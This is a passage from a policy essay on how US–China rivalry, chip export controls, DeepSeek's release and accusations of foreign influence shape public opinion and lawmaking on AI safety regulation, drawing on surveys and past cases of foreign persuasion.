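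These results are consistent with each other if thinking about China changes some people's views, but not enough to reverse a large majority. They are weaker evidence of what voters would do if a real law seemed to be making the country lose its lead, because choosing caution in a poll has no consequences for the respondent.

Americans are also more willing to cooperate on AI than their fear of China might suggest. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults for RAND, an American research organisation, in March and April 2025. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI and their concern about Chinese leadership, and 72% gave each a score of six or more out of ten. They were also asked whom they would trust most to run very capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", so many people had no firm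 opinion, but the most popular kinds of organisation were multinational and public-private partnerships.

In their statistical model, each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the US government, rather than none of the above, by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private companies by about 11%. It had no clear effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. People who worry about China therefore seem to want Americans in charge, but the worry does not clearly turn them against international arrangements. The question did not specify whether the multinational partnership would include China.

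Most other surveys ask about allies. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Coordinating with allies on standards had the support of 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans, while 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls. Gallup found that only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to develop AI without partners.

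Campaigners for international AI rules start with less public support in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, than elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which people in seven countries compared sets of rules with varying features. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and American respondents had no clear preference.

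### A rival's progress

A rival can also change the debate by building an impressive AI system. People who would distrust the rival's recommendations may still believe a demonstration.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI later told The New York Times that the match was a sort of Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. That October the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a research plan. Elsa Kania, an American specialist in Chinese military technology, told the Times in 2018 that these documents seemed to have prompted China's own strategy.

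The State Council published that strategy in July 2017, aiming to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its opening pages noted that the main developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. The American research plan had likewise pointed to China, with a chart showing that Chinese researchers were publishing more deep learning papers than Americans.

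The State Council had made AI one of the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before the AlphaGo match, so AlphaGo did not create Beijing's interest in AI. The foreign examples more likely helped people who already wanted a bigger effort. The science ministry gained a coordinating role, and in November 2017 it chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. There is little sign that opponents of safety measures benefited, partly because there were few measures to oppose. The plan itself said China should be able to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025.

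DeepSeek had a more direct effect on arguments about regulation in Washington. The Chinese company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed almost as well as OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that it showed Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order, which he said had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same.

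But Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, before it alarmed anyone in Washington. DeepSeek gave Sacks a better justification for a decision that Trump had already made. It also helped people who wanted quite different things:

- Amodei argued that the release made export controls on chips more important.
- Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting American AI development off from China altogether.
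- OpenAI told the White House in March that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws.

OpenAI's request is the clearest case of Chinese progress strengthening an argument against regulation. The argument did not win in Congress that year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China. But in December the president ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, and the order described a race with adversaries for supremacy.

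DeepSeek's release did not turn the public against rules either. Swartz also describes a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, taken two months after the release, in which a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive abroad. According to Pew Research Center (2026), more Americans now think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is. They may have leaned that way for years, since in GovAI's earlier survey 52% rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% rated American research that highly.

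Politicians and officials may respond more to the race than voters do. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes her, argues that the race narrative has distorted the debate in both countries. If she is right, invoking China should also help pass safety measures, as it has for export controls.

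*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that Beijing's lenient rules may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. In a race, each government fears that a binding limit will restrain it more than its rival. That fear could plausibly explain why both might avoid binding limits, but a government that wants growth has reason to be lenient even without a rival, so lenient rules alone are poor evidence that the race caused them.

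### Chip controls and Chinese self-reliance

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Critics say the controls strengthened the Chinese officials and companies who wanted to stop depending on American technology. This matters for AI safety because supporters regard the controls as a safety measure, and because the controls may make Chinese officials suspicious of other American proposals.

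Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made a version of the critics' case. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, he says that China already has plenty of computing power thanks to Huawei, and that the United States will lose control of the underlying technology if Nvidia cannot sell there. He also says that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better. The newsletter replies that these claims contradict each other. Huang also has an obvious commercial interest. The newsletter estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and a lead of about seven months in model capabilities, which gives Americans time to prepare defences. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

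Liang's complaint helps explain how the controls could strengthen advocates of self-reliance without changing anyone's mind. A company that wants the best chips has a reason to resist when officials tell it to buy inferior Chinese ones. Once Washington forbids the sale, the company has less reason to resist and becomes a customer for Huawei. This resembles synergistic linkage in reverse more than a backlash of opinion.

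The reply is that China's policy of self-reliance came first. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan the next year. In 2016, Xi Jinping warned that dependence on others for core technology was the country's greatest hidden danger. The effort grew over the fund's three rounds.

| Round | Year | Size | Increase on the previous round | American restrictions by then |
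|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | – | None on AI chips |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 47% | Measures against ZTE and Huawei |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 69% | Controls on advanced chips and equipment |

The largest increase came after the 2022 controls, as the critics would expect, but the fund was already growing quickly. Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from American suppliers in 2018 and 2019, so American actions influenced even the second round. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway, and they made Chinese companies more willing to support it.

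An American official's public remark may also have helped advocates of self-reliance in China, even while the United States was relaxing its export controls. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that some Chinese leaders had found this insulting, and that regulators had then moved to discourage purchases. But the regulators may have had other reasons, since they had also questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and had a domestic industry to protect.

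The chip export controls are more likely to hurt Amodei's credibility in China than to hurt China's own safety work. A Chinese official who wants to reject his appeal for a slower pace can point to his support for the controls and need not discuss the danger. A country can test AI models and guard against loss of control with its own chips, and none of this shows that self-reliance has made China less willing to do so.

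### Accusations of serving foreign interests

Americans who oppose AI safety measures can also attack supporters of those measures for their foreign contacts. The Sanders panel is the best-documented case. On the day of the event, Stoll wrote in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative news site The Daily Wire, that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir, said in the article that China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back, and that he found it hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or merely naive.

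The article's evidence was mostly about institutions. Tsinghua University, where Xue Lan teaches, receives money from the Chinese state and works with the government and the military, and Stoll linked it to a cyber-espionage campaign in 2018. These ties are real, and anyone listening to Xue should know about them, but they do not show that Beijing directed him or Sanders. Stoll himself reported that Sanders had proposed an AI moratorium the previous December, months before the panel.

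In November 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked the attorney general to look into foreign influence on American AI policy. He named the Centre for the Governance of AI, then based in Britain, and suggested that it might have had to register as a foreign agent. This was a legitimate question, because American law covers political work for private foreign organisations as well as for governments. But being based abroad and having influential contacts is not evidence that an organisation is directed by a foreign government, and no public case against the centre followed.

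The largest funder of AI safety work has been an American, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but two other important donors are foreign citizens. Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian who helped build Skype. Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a very large gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Critics can fairly say that foreigners pay for some of the advocacy Americans hear. This does not mean that the donors act for Estonia or Canada, neither of which would gain much from slowing American AI.

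The accusations have had no measurable effect on public opinion. The AI Policy Institute's survey found large majorities for safety rules six weeks after the panel, but nobody asked the same questions just before it. Any effect is easier to see among campaigners such as Brendan Steinhauser, who distanced himself from the panel's message. If other conservatives do the same, the accusations will have made it harder for Chinese scientists to find the Republican partners they most need, even if nobody believes that Sanders serves Beijing.

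### When foreign messages help and when they harm

Direct evidence on AI is scarcer than evidence on human rights, war and arms control, so most of the conditions below come from research in those fields.

| | More likely to help | More likely to harm | Evidence on AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | A source the audience respects | A rival government, or someone who seems to speak for it | Reactions to the Sanders panel; no experiment | Experiments by Gruffydd-Jones and by Grieco and colleagues |
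| Audience | Undecided people, or those who distrust their own leader | People with strong national pride who suspect the source's motives | Polls on China and AI rules, which do not vary the messenger | The same experiments |
| Publicity | Private talks, or a text without insults | A public rebuke that opponents or state media can use | The private talks on nuclear weapons; Lutnick's remark, perhaps | The *People's Daily*'s choice of criticism |
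| Support at home | A respected group already argues for the measure | Only one political camp does | China's AI experts; the Sanders panel | The Bonn summit and the ABM Treaty, with Iraq a partial exception |

Messengers can be more persuasive when they speak against their own apparent interests. An American hawk expects Chinese scientists to recommend that the United States slow down, so he learns little when they do. He would learn more if they described a dangerous accident at a Chinese laboratory, or if their government accepted inspections of its laboratories. Nobody has tested this in debates about AI, but it would explain why the panel gave sceptics so little reason to reconsider.

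Publicity determines who hears a foreign appeal. Suppose an appeal wins over 10% of the people who trust its source and repels 5% of those who do not. It gains support overall only if more than a third of the audience trusts the source. The organisers of a private meeting can invite such an audience, but a senator who streams a discussion online cannot choose who watches, and his opponents will choose which parts other people see. Secrecy is also risky, because a private meeting that later becomes public may look like what the accusers describe.

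Support at home matters most when the aim is to change policy. Foreign officials persuaded some Americans to oppose the Iraq War even though few leading American politicians agreed with them, so changing opinions does not always require a domestic ally. But those opinions did not stop the invasion. The defenders of the ABM Treaty had both foreign allies and the support of a leading American politician, Senator Sam Nunn.
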